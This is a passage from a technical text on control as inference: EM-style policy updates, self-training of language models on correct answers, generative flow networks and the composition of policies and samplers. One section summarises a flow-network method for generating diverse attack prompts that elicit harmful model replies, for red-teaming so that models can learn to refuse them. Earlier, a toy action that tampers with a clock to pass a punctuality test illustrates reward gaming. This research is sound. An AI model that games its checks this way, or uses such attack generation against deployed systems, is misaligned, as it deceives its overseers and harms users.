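Advantage-weighted regression (Peng et al., 2019) uses exponentiated advantages to train neural networks on stored data. Computing an advantage involves subtracting the state's average return, which corrects a distortion in the original regression. Suppose an agent visits two states equally often and at first picks each action with equal probability. The actions are worth 100 and 101 in one state and 0 and 1 in the other. The better action is worth 1 more in both states, but weights proportional to return give the first state about 200 times as much weight in the M-step. This does no harm if the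 policy can fit every state perfectly, but a neural network usually has to trade accuracy in some states for accuracy in others.

### Convergence and the support of the initial policy

If the agent computes values exactly and can represent any policy, one round with untransformed rewards gives:

π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

This is the same update as conditioning on success. Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeating it leads to an optimal policy, provided all rewards are positive and the initial policy gives every action some probability. Each round multiplies the ratio of two actions' probabilities by the ratio of their values. The values never fall and can't exceed the best achievable return, so they converge. If an action's value stays below another's by a fixed proportion, its probability then shrinks geometrically.

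Brun and Sun allow rewards of zero and initial policies that leave out some actions. In that case the limit is the best policy that uses only the actions the initial policy sometimes takes in each state. An action that starts with probability zero keeps it, because no successful run ever includes that action. The update also can't improve the policy in a state from which the initial policy never earns a reward.

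For one-step problems, Brun and Sun prove that the policy comes within ε of the best expected reward after at most this many rounds, rounded up:

min { log((1 − D) / (Dε)) / log E, log(1/D) / ε }

D is the initial probability of the best action, and E is the best reward divided by the second-best. For the traveller, D is 0.5 and E is 1.8. With ε at 0.01, the bound is therefore 8 rounds, and an exact calculation shows that 7 are enough. For Russo's slot machines, coming within 0.001 takes 110 rounds, though the bound is 346.

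The bound grows slowly as the starting probability falls. If the traveller initially took the road one time in a million, the bound would rise from 8 rounds to 32. Under exact conditioning, a tiny probability therefore behaves very differently from zero. The action that tampers with the clock always passes the punctuality test, so its probability rises from 1% at the start to 5% after ten rounds and exceeds 50% in the 38th.

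With sampled runs, a rare action can disappear from the policy by chance. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and if the policy is stored as a table, the update would then set that action's probability to zero permanently. A neural network usually leaves some probability on actions missing from its training data, so the support restriction is less strict for networks. But the network can't learn that a rare action is good until the action appears in a successful run.

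For longer problems with a discount factor, Štrupl and colleagues show that if there are finitely many states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but they don't say how many rounds must pass first. Brun and Sun give an explicit limit on the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε, which grows as (1/ε)^p. For example, if the discount factor is 0.9, values lie between 0 and 1, and every state has an action worth at least 0.5 under the initial policy, then p is about 98 and the limit for an error of 0.1 is more than 10^98 rounds. They describe this as a worst-case limit and expect typical problems to converge faster.

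Policy iteration needs far fewer rounds than EM, as Brun and Sun acknowledge, but it picks a single action in each state. EM keeps trying every supported action, which lets an agent estimate values from its own runs. Neither proof covers policies with limited flexibility, such as most neural networks. With these policies, EM can stop at one that small changes don't improve, even if a much better one exists.

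### Training language models on their own correct answers

The same two steps can train a language model, with the problem as the state and the whole written answer as the action. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) calls its version ReST-EM. In the E-step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems. An automatic check keeps the solutions with the right final answer and the programs that pass their tests. The M-step trains the model on the solutions and programs that remain.

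Singh and colleagues made two practical changes. They used at most ten solutions per problem, because easy problems would otherwise supply most of the training data. They also started each M-step from the original model instead of the latest one. On coding problems, the second change gave similar scores on the task itself and clearly better scores on a different coding test.

Repeating the steps helped in mathematics. The largest model answered 41% of the test problems correctly after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On coding, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the second lowered the test score even though performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the coding set was about a third the size of the mathematics set.

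Training on the model's own solutions also led to higher test scores than training on human-written ones, in a comparison that used about 5,000 problems with one solution each. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily from text similar to its own output.

The support restriction limits learning on problems that the model almost never solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that none of its 32 attempts is correct, so the problem usually adds nothing to the training data. The largest gains came on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

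An earlier method, STaR, tries to overcome this limit by showing the model the correct answer to an unsolved problem and asking for the reasoning. In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that this produced many more solutions with incorrect reasoning but the right answer. The check covers only the final answer, so the M-step would train the model to imitate those solutions too.

In 2025, Wei Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT, a close relative of ReST-EM that trains only on rewarded answers, with reinforcement learning methods that also use the wrong answers. They found that RAFT was competitive on mathematical reasoning with PPO and with GRPO, a newer policy-gradient method. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding problems on which every answer was wrong.

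Training on success may still narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Singh and colleagues checked this by counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. Their trained model beat the original at every number of attempts they tried, though its lead was usually largest with a single attempt. In a 2025 study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, Yang Yue and colleagues found that the original models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts.

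## Sampling in proportion to reward with generative flow networks

Repeated expectation-maximization leads a policy towards the single best action, but some tasks need many different good answers. For example, a chemist looking for a drug might use a cheap computer score to choose 200 molecules for an expensive laboratory test. If all 200 closely resemble the top-scoring molecule, and that molecule's score is wrong, the chemist will probably find nothing.

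Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced generative flow networks (GFlowNets) for problems like this. A flow network is a policy that builds an object piece by piece. Training adjusts the policy until each finished object x appears with probability:

P(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x′)

The target probability of an object x is R(x)/Z, where R(x) is a positive score and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible objects. A molecule with twice the score of another should therefore appear twice as often. The same distribution is the posterior of a probabilistic program that picks a finished object uniformly at random and uses a factor statement to add log R(x) to its log weight. R therefore corresponds to exponentiated reward in control as inference, and log R corresponds to reward divided by temperature.

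The molecule task in the 2021 paper has up to 10^16 states, so nobody could run that program by listing every object. A flow network does most of its computation during training and then generates each sample in a single pass.

### Flows through partial objects

The name comes from an analogy with water in pipes. Water enters at the empty object, and each pipe leads from a partial object to the same object with one more piece. The amount flowing into a partial object must equal the amount flowing out, and R(x) units drain away at each finished object x. The total entering at the start is then Z. The policy chooses each next step in proportion to the flow:

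P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

Bengio and colleagues prove that this policy visits a partial object s with probability F(s)/Z, so it finishes at x with probability R(x)/Z.

The flows matter most when the same object can be built in several ways. Suppose a builder puts two beads in a bag. The finished bag can be aa or ab, and each has a reward of 1. There is one way to build aa, but two ways to build ab, because either bead can go in first.

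| Method | First bead is a | Second bead is a, if the first was | Bag aa | Bag ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log R plus an entropy bonus | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Flow network | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The entropy bonus makes the three building sequences equally likely, and two of them lead to ab. The flow network sends one unit of water to each finished bag. If half of the water for ab takes each route, 1.5 units pass through the partial bag a and 0.5 through the partial bag b, which gives the probabilities in the second row.

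In general, the first method samples x in proportion to n(x) × R(x), where n(x) is the number of ways to build x. Three different pieces can be added in six orders and ten in about 3.6 million, so this method can sample large objects far more often than in proportion to their reward.

The first row is the correct posterior over building sequences, but the chemist wants a distribution over molecules and doesn't care how the program generated them. Changing the action prior doesn't fix the problem. If the beads allowed at each step had equal prior probabilities, as in control as inference, ab would get 3/4.

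### Trajectory balance

The first training method, flow matching, penalizes any difference between the logarithm of the flow into a partial object and the logarithm of the flow out. This requires a list of every way to reach that object. A later method, detailed balance, checks one step at a time:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′)

The backward policy P_B gives the probability that a construction passing through s′ came from s. For the bag ab, an equal split gives each of the two routes a backward probability of 1/2.

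Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, multiply these equations along a whole construction. The intermediate flows cancel, leaving:

Z × ∏ₜ P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) = R(x) × ∏ₜ P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)

Training minimizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

loss = [log Z + Σₜ log P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) − log R(x) − Σₜ log P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)]²

For a bag that receives a and then b, the left side of the equation is 2 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and the right side is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The program learns Z as an additional parameter, so it doesn't need to add up the rewards.

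If the loss is zero for every possible construction, the policy samples exactly in proportion to reward. The training examples don't have to come from the current policy, provided they eventually cover every construction. A program can reuse old examples or add random actions to explore.

The designer can fix the backward policy or let the program learn it. This choice affects how much flow each route to an object carries, but not the total flow to that object. Whitammer and colleagues found that learning the backward policy made training much faster on a 64-by-64 grid, probably because the program could learn whichever solution was easiest to represent.

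### The link with entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

Researchers initially thought that flow networks were equivalent to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning only when each object had a single construction. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that a change in the reward makes them equivalent in general. For a fixed backward policy, they use a temperature of 1 and set:

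reward for a building step from s to s′ = log P_B(s | s′)

reward for finishing x = log R(x)

In the bead example, each route to ab now includes a reward of log(1/2), or −0.69. This halves the weight of each route, so the routes to ab together count as much as the single route to aa. The correction works for any number of routes because their backward probabilities add up to 1. With this correction, the soft value of a partial object is the logarithm of its flow.

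In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) extend the correction to other temperatures and to tasks with rewards along the way. They also show that trajectory balance is the same, up to a constant factor, as path consistency learning, an entropy-regularized method from 2017. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also links these networks to ordinary reinforcement learning through the value of a policy that acts at random.

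Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning methods in the 2021 comparison didn't include backward-policy rewards or keep the temperature at 1, so their target distribution was different. With the corrected rewards, a variant of soft Q-learning converged faster on grids than the flow-network methods with the same fixed backward policy, and it found more distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than any of them. The advantage of flow networks over the 2021 baselines therefore came at least partly from the choice of target.

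The correction is unnecessary when every object can be constructed in the same number of ways. The most important case is text written from left to right, since each text can be constructed in only one way.

Generative flow networks usually assume that each construction step has a deterministic result, so they avoid control as inference's excessive optimism about random outcomes. Deleu and colleagues say there is no agreed way to extend them to random environments where an object can be built in several ways.

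### Molecules and peptides

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on molecules built from ready-made blocks, with 100 to 2,000 possible actions at each step. The reward was a neural network's estimate of how well a molecule would bind to a particular protein. The network was trained on about 300,000 molecules to predict the results of a docking simulation, which itself approximates real binding.

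In its best run, the flow network found 2,339 different molecules with a score above 8. Only 39 of them were among the 233 such molecules in its training data. The network's top 1,000 molecules were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for MARS (a Markov chain sampler) and 0.62 for PPO.

In a second experiment, the docking simulation checked 200 new molecules per round, and the neural network learned from the results. The flow network consistently found better molecules than MARS, and its best ones were again more varied. This is stronger evidence than a high score from the neural network alone, because the simulation could reveal the neural network's errors. The results don't show that the molecules would work in a laboratory.

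Whitammer and colleagues generated peptides, which are short proteins, of up to 60 amino acids. The reward was a classifier's probability that a peptide would kill microbes. They drew 2,048 peptides with each method and kept the 100 with the highest rewards:

| Method | Average reward | Average number of edits between two peptides |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.85 | 18.4 |
| Flow matching | 0.78 | 12.6 |
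| Soft actor-critic | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| Markov chain sampling | 0.75 | 12.6 |

Each peptide has only one construction here, so the many-paths correction can't explain these differences. They come from how well each method trained.

### Reasoning chains and attack prompts

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) first asked a language model for a uniformly random whole number from 0 to 100, and it strongly favoured some numbers. Training with PPO taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution badly skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward and so any mix of them scored equally well. After training with a flow-network loss, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution was about 0.0001, down from 3.37.

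They then applied the method to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer:

P(reasoning | question, answer) ∝ P(reasoning and answer | question)

A language model can easily compute the right side for a given piece of reasoning, but it can't sample directly from the left side because the answer comes after the reasoning. Hu and colleagues therefore use the right side as the reward for a flow network. The trained model can write several lines of reasoning for a new question and combine their answers.

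With ten labelled examples, this improved accuracy at recognizing subjective statements by 10.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. On arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, the method beat both ordinary fine-tuning and PPO by 63%. However, as with STaR, faulty reasoning can get a high reward if it makes the correct answer likely.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used flow networks to find prompts that elicit harmful replies, so that developers can train models to refuse them. Their reward combines a classifier's judgment of the replies with how natural the prompt looks to a reference language model:

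R(prompt) = exp(average log P(toxic | reply) / β) × P_ref(prompt)^(1/γ)

Here β and γ are temperatures. The formula averages over the target model's random replies before exponentiating, which avoids the risk-seeking backup. Suppose the replies to a prompt have a toxicity score of 1 half the time and 0.0001 the other half. With β = 1, this part of the prompt's reward is 0.01, although the average toxicity is 0.5.

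The two temperatures were difficult to balance. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with almost equal toxicity rewards, but the reference model makes one of them more than 10^24 times as probable under the combined reward as either of the others. Lowering β to give toxicity more weight would probably lead the policy to prompts that exploit classifier errors.

A second stage addresses this. It collects all prompts that pass thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then trains a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them, weighting each equally. The resulting prompts were more varied and effective than those of other methods, and they often worked on models not used in training. Models trained to refuse these prompts also resisted attacks from other reinforcement learning methods. But the second stage ignores differences in reward among the collected prompts, so the final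 model no longer samples in proportion to R. The results therefore mainly support using flow networks for exploration.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to models that write long solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The target distribution is:

π(answer | question) ∝ π_ref(answer | question) × exp(β × r)

The reference policy π_ref is the original model, and r is the reward, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across eight answers to the same question. The target is of the same kind as in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. A small neural network estimates log Z for each question.

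Zhu and colleagues set β to 15. If four of the eight answers are right, each right answer has a rescaled reward of 1 and each wrong answer has −1. This multiplies a right answer's weight by e^30, or about 10^13, relative to a wrong answer's. The target distribution therefore preserves variety among right answers but gives wrong ones almost no probability.

Answers could have up to 8,000 tokens, and adding so many log-probabilities made training unstable. FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, which also changes the target. At a loss of zero, the policy would be:

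π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(length × (β × r − log Z))

Two correct answers of different lengths would therefore no longer keep their original relative probabilities.

| Test | FlowRL | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mathematics tests, larger model | 48.4% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| Six mathematics tests, smaller model | 35.6% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, average over 16 attempts | 37.4% | 35.1% | 32.8% |
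| LiveCodeBench, at least one of 16 correct | 56.3% | 54.5% | 52.3% |

The averages hide some losses. On the AMC 2023 competition, for example, the smaller model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 64.5% with GRPO.

FlowRL also trains on answers from slightly older versions of the model, and it depends heavily on a correction for this. Without the correction, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, below both PPO and GRPO. In theory, a loss of zero means the same thing whichever version generated the answers, so this result suggests that training stops well short of the exact solution.

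Another language model rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems as almost twice as diverse as PPO's. On LiveCodeBench, FlowRL led PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy and by 1.8 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If the added diversity helped FlowRL solve more problems, its lead might be expected to grow with more attempts. The coding results are therefore clearer evidence that FlowRL is more accurate than that it can solve a wider range of problems.

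Earlier in 2025, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used trajectory balance to speed up the training of language models. Because the loss can use older answers, some machines can generate new answers while others train the model.

### How the exponent concentrates samples

A designer can make a flow network more selective by raising the reward to a power β, so that the network samples in proportion to R(x)^β. A higher exponent has the same effect as a lower temperature. The exponent also determines how well proportional sampling limits the damage from an error in the score.

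Suppose 10,000 ordinary objects each have a reward of 1, and an error gives one flawed object a reward of 100. A maximizer always picks the flawed object. A perfect flow network with an exponent of 1 picks it in 100 of every 10,100 samples, or about 1% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the share is 50%. With an exponent of 4, the flawed object has a weight of 100 million and each ordinary object still has a weight of 1, so the flawed object makes up 99.99% of the samples.

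Keeping the exponent low isn't always practical, because good objects may be rare. Suppose there are a million ordinary objects with a reward of 1, 100 good ones with a reward of 10, and one flawed object with a mistaken reward of 100:

| Exponent | Share of good objects | Share of the flawed object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 48% |
| 4 | 1% | 98% |

At an exponent of 1, the error does little harm, but only one sample in a thousand is good. Increasing the exponent yields more good samples at first, but eventually almost every sample is the flawed object. Tiapkin and colleagues used exponents from 4 to 16 in their molecule experiments. Whether such values are risky depends on how much too high an object's score can be and how many ordinary objects could be sampled instead.

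Dilution also works only if few objects share the error. If the first example had 5,000 flawed objects with a reward of 100 each, they would make up 98% of the samples even at an exponent of 1. This can happen with text if a phrase that wrongly raises the score fits into thousands of different answers.

### Missed objects and slow learning

The guarantee for trajectory balance assumes zero loss on every possible construction, but training includes only some of them. If a program never built the bag aa during training, it could learn a Z of 1 and always build ab. Its loss would be zero on every training example, even though half of the correct distribution was missing.

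Bengio and colleagues studied this risk on a four-dimensional grid with 16 high-reward regions near the corners and very low rewards between them. Their flow network found all the regions faster than PPO or a Markov chain sampler, even when the rewards in between were only 0.001. The regular layout probably helped, because a neural network can generalize from the corners it has found to the others. An isolated region with no such pattern would be harder to find.

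Long constructions also slow learning. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that flow matching and detailed balance need many updates to carry an error in the final reward back to the early steps. Trajectory balance adjusts all the steps at once, but its updates can be noisier.

Whitammer and colleagues compared the methods on strings of 120 bits, varying how many bits the program added at each step. Flow matching did worse when it had to take more steps, while trajectory balance did well throughout. But when Deleu and colleagues generated evolutionary trees from six sets of biological data, detailed balance matched the target distribution more closely than trajectory balance on four of them.

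It is also difficult to recognize a useful part that many good objects share. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) proposes guided trajectory balance, which chooses the routes to each finished object so that more flow passes through these shared parts.

Checking the result is difficult when Z is unknown, because nobody can compute the correct probability of any object. Researchers usually measure the correlation between log P(x) and log R(x) over a set of test objects. For a perfect sampler, the two differ only by log Z, so the correlation is 1. They may also have to estimate P(x), because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to build x.

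A sampler can have a high correlation despite two serious errors. It may never visit some region, and the correlation won't show this if the test set contains no objects from that region. It may also have the wrong exponent. A policy that samples in proportion to R(x)² instead of R(x) still has a correlation of exactly 1, although it would raise the flawed object's share in the first example from 1% to 50%. The slope of the line relating log P(x) to log R(x) reveals this second error, because it would be 2 instead of 1. Deleu and colleagues report such slopes alongside their correlations.

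## Combining tasks: products, mixtures and reused solutions

A flow network learns to sample for one reward, but a chemist usually wants a molecule that binds to its target, is easy to make and resembles known drugs. Training a new network for every combination of properties would take a lot of compute, since ten properties have more than a thousand combinations. Solutions such as policies and trained samplers usually don't combine exactly, although task definitions do.

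### "Both" and "either"

Suppose three outcomes have equal prior probability, and two tasks succeed with different probabilities under each:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that task one succeeds | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability that task two succeeds | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Posterior if both succeed | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Posterior if one task, picked by a fair coin, succeeds | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
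| Posterior if at least one succeeds | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

A program for "both" has two conditions, so the likelihoods multiply. The products are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.09, and dividing each by their total gives the third row. Multiplying them assumes that, for a given outcome, success at one task doesn't change the chance of success at the other.

"Either" has two readings. The program can toss a coin and test only the task that the coin picks, which averages the likelihoods to 0.5 for outcome A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. Or it can accept a run if at least one task succeeds. The probability of acceptance is then the sum of the two likelihoods minus the probability that both tasks succeed, which is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84 for B and 0.91 for A and C. Without the subtraction, runs in which both tasks succeed would count twice, and B would get 1.2. B is the most probable outcome under the first reading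 and the least probable under the second. The two readings agree when the tasks can never both succeed.

### What conditioning adds to a sum of rewards

Rewards combine just as well as likelihoods. If the likelihoods are exp(r₁/α) and exp(r₂/α), their product is exp((r₁ + r₂)/α), so requiring both tasks means adding their rewards. The mixture, in which a fair coin picks the task, also corresponds to an ordinary reward, α log(½ exp(r₁/α) + ½ exp(r₂/α)). An agent that maximizes reward can use either formula, so conditioning can't express more than rewards can.

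Defining tasks as probabilistic programs can make the right formula for combining them easier to find. Suppose one plan completes the first task for certain and the second with probability 0.3, while another completes each with probability 0.6. If the outcomes are independent, the second plan is more likely to complete both tasks, 0.36 to 0.30. Multiplying the probabilities or adding their logarithms gives this ranking, while adding the probabilities themselves favors the first plan, 1.3 to 1.2.

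Probabilities also have a common scale. A success rate of 0.9 means the same thing for every task, whereas combining a reward in euros with one in minutes requires an exchange rate. But this advantage comes from measuring the success rates, and exponentiating an arbitrary reward doesn't calibrate it. For example, doubling the rewards for task one would square its likelihoods and change the posterior for "both" to 0.26, 0.71 and 0.03.

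"Either" also depends on how hard the tasks are overall. If task two were ten times less likely to succeed under every outcome, its posterior and the posterior for "both" would stay the same. The coin version of "either" would change to 0.52, 0.38 and 0.11, because most successes would now come from task one. The two tasks' normalized posteriors therefore aren't enough to compute this version of "either".

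Hard conditions can be combined without a common scale, because a run that violates any of them gets weight zero, however high its reward. A maximizer can also handle hard constraints, so this benefit isn't specific to inference. But each added condition makes acceptable runs rarer. If six independent conditions each accept one run in ten, only one run in a million satisfies all six.

### Why solutions don't simply combine

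Even in a one-step problem, multiplying two posteriors counts the prior twice. Suppose an option has a prior probability of 10% and neither task changes it. The combined probability should also be 10%, but multiplying the two posteriors and rescaling gives 1.2%. Dividing the product by the prior once before rescaling corrects this.

*PoEM* (2026) applies this remedy to language models that start from the same reference model π_ref. If π₁ and π₂ are the exact KL-regularized solutions for two rewards, the solution for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is:

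π(text) ∝ π_ref(text) × [π₁(text)/π_ref(text)]^w₁ × [π₂(text)/π_ref(text)]^w₂

This holds for whole texts. Multiplying the next-token probabilities in the same way generally gives a different distribution, because it leaves out how likely each token is to lead to a good ending. Masking differs from conditioning for the same reason.

Policies for longer tasks have this problem too. Suppose a shopper wants good bread and good cheese but has time for only one shop. One street has a baker, worth 1 for bread and 0 for cheese, and a cheesemonger, worth 0 for bread and 1 for cheese. The other street has a supermarket, worth 0.75 for each. The combined reward is the average of the bread and cheese rewards.

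With equal priors and a temperature of 0.1, the street with the specialists has a value of 0.93 for bread alone, because the shopper would go to the baker, and the same value for cheese alone, because the shopper would go to the cheesemonger. Averaging the value functions gives 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the supermarket, and the shopper picks the specialists' street 86% of the time. But the shopper can't visit both specialists, so the street's true value is 0.50, and the correct policy picks it only 8% of the time.

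Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proved a limit on this error for maximum-entropy policies. They measured how much the two policies disagree in each state with the Rényi divergence. The averaged value is never too low, and it is too high by at most the largest discounted sum of this divergence that any sequence of actions could produce. A second bound limits how much value the combined policy loses. Haarnoja and colleagues say this bound is probably quite loose, but it shows that policies combine better when they overlap. It guarantees nothing for two different deterministic policies, because their divergence is infinite.

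Their simulated arm learned to push a cylinder to a given horizontal position, or to a given vertical position, and they then combined the two value functions. They compared soft Q-learning with DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy. The table gives the average distance from the target:

| Target | Soft Q-learning, trained directly | Soft Q-learning, combined | DDPG, trained directly | DDPG, combined |
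|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Combining worked about as well as training from scratch, but DDPG's results show that this approach can work without the guarantee. The two goals hardly conflict here, because a cylinder can be at any height when it reaches the right horizontal position.

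Haarnoja and colleagues combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle and tested the result on a real robot. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in 3 of 10 trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10.

### Correcting for disagreement

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, derived the exact error and showed how to learn it. For equal weights:

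Q(s, a) = ½Q₁(s, a) + ½Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

C(s, a) = −αγ E[log Σ √(π₁(a′ | s′) π₂(a′ | s′)) × exp(−C(s′, a′)/α)]

The sum is over the next actions, and γ is the discount factor. If the policies agree from the next state onwards, the sum is 1 and the correction C is zero. On the specialists' street, one policy almost always chooses the baker and the other the cheesemonger, so the sum is 0.013. With no discounting, C is 0.43, which reduces the value from 0.93 to the correct 0.50.

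Hunt and colleagues compared this correction with simple averaging and with generalized policy improvement, which evaluates each old policy on the new task and uses the best result for each action. Generalized policy improvement guarantees a policy at least as good as any of the old ones. It would send the shopper to the supermarket, because it checks the first action separately. It can fail when a good plan requires several moves in a row that no old policy would make.

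To test this, they gave each of two tasks its own reward of 1 in a separate place and put a shared reward of 0.75 elsewhere. A simulated point moving in two dimensions reached the shared reward with the correction, but not with averaging or generalized policy improvement. A simulated ant with eight controllable joints almost always reached it with either the correction or generalized policy improvement, but not with averaging.

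The correction takes extra learning because a neural network has to estimate C from experience for each pair of policies and each relative weight. Combining more than two tasks makes this much harder. *Lever* (2026) avoids the problem in its basic setting by training its stored policies with a discount factor of zero. This makes the correction zero, but the policies then don't account for later rewards.

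### When value functions add exactly

Solutions for "either" do combine exactly in linearly solvable control, where the controller pays a KL penalty for changing a system's passive dynamics. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considers tasks that differ only in their final reward f. If z₁ and z₂ are the exponentiated values for two such tasks, the derivation takes three lines:

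z₁(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) z₁(s′), and likewise for z₂

w₁z₁(s) + w₂z₂(s) = exp(r(s)) Σ p(s′ | s) [w₁z₁(s′) + w₂z₂(s′)]

At the final states, w₁z₁(s) + w₂z₂(s) = w₁ exp(f₁(s)) + w₂ exp(f₂(s))

The weighted sum therefore solves the task whose final reward is the logarithm of the last expression. The best controller for this task is a mixture of the old ones, with controller k weighted by wₖzₖ(s) divided by the sum of these terms over all the controllers.

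Suppose a drifting boat has a 20% chance of ending up in the north harbour and a 5% chance of ending up in the south one. If either harbour is acceptable, z is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the best controller gives the northern controller 80% of the weight. If the current carries the boat south, the southern controller gets more weight.

The two values can't be combined this way for "both". Multiplying them gives 0.01, even though no boat can finish in two harbours. Looking ahead means averaging over what may happen next, and while the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the average of a product generally isn't the product of the averages.

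The result requires the tasks to have the same passive dynamics, the same rewards along the way and the same set of final states. The new task's exponentiated final reward must also be a weighted sum of the old tasks' exponentiated final rewards. If a storm lowers the reward for crossing one stretch of water, every z function must be recomputed. The usual limits on what the controller can change still apply.

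Todorov mixed controllers for two targets in a model of a human arm with about 20 million states. The simulated hand went to one target or the other, depending on where it started, and could switch targets if knocked off course. In another example, he approximated the solution for a new goal with 40 or 70 components in a problem with 4,163 final states. The approximation was accurate in most places, but near the edge some values of z were negative and therefore had no logarithm. Haarnoja and colleagues argue that performing both tasks at once is more useful for robots than performing either one, since robots usually have to reach a target and also avoid obstacles.

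### Combining trained samplers

Trained samplers show the same difference between sums and products. Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, proved that a mixture of flow networks has an exact policy:

P(s′ | s) = Σ P(network i | s) × Pᵢ(s′ | s)

The first factor is the probability that network i built the partial object s. It plays the same role as the weights in Todorov's mixture, and a classifier can learn it from examples that the networks generate.

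For "both", Garipov and colleagues use a harmonic mean, p₁(x)p₂(x)/(p₁(x) + p₂(x)), which they derive by conditioning. A program draws an object from one of two networks at random. It then samples twice, independently, from the correct posterior over which network produced the object, and keeps the object if the first sample is network one and the second is network two. The program rarely keeps objects that only one network tends to produce. With the posteriors for tasks one and two above, the harmonic mean gives 0.19, 0.63 and 0.19, close to the exact product.

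Sampling from this distribution piece by piece requires a classifier that predicts from a partial object whether the finished object will pass. This classifier plays the same role as the backward message in control as inference. Training it is the main work the method requires, although the original networks stay unchanged.

Garipov and colleagues trained three networks to generate molecules that scored well for binding, ease of synthesis or resemblance to known drugs. They drew 5,000 molecules from each network and each combination:

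| Source | High on binding and ease of synthesis | High on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Network for binding | 29% | 5% |
| Network for ease of synthesis | 23% | 5% |
| Network for resemblance to drugs | 13% | 13% |
| Combination of binding and ease of synthesis | 72% | 18% |
| Combination of all three | 59% | 49% |

The combinations clearly do better than their parts. The table doesn't include a network trained directly on all three scores, so it doesn't show how much quality the shortcut loses.

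Diffusion models generate images or actions by gradually removing noise. At each noise level, a model learns a score, which is the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. The scores of two distributions add when the distributions are multiplied, but using the sum of two diffusion models' scores in the usual sampling procedure generates the wrong distribution, even if both models are perfect. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* that adding noise averages over clean images, so multiplying two noisy distributions differs from adding noise to their product.

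Du and colleagues' remedy keeps the summed scores but makes several random moves at each noise level, so that the samples settle into the multiplied distribution before the noise decreases. At zero noise, that distribution is the correct product. These moves take more computation and are exact only with a further acceptance test, which requires a model that provides probabilities as well as scores. Mixtures also need the ratio of the models' normalizing constants, which Du and colleagues assumed to be 1.

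Robotics researchers now combine diffusion policies in a similar way. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) takes weighted averages of the scores of pretrained robot policies, and *CFG-Policy* (2026) combines a frozen policy with one that is still learning. *CFG-Policy* notes that the combined score is exact at each noise level, but that the final actions follow the intended distribution only if the levels are approximately consistent with one another. Even a perfect sampler would not solve the shopper's problem, because each policy may base its action on a different future.

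### Combining world models

A modeller can also build the simulator from separate parts. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write many small programs, each describing one regularity in a video game. One might predict that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" moves the player left. Their product predicts the next observation:

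P(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ Pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

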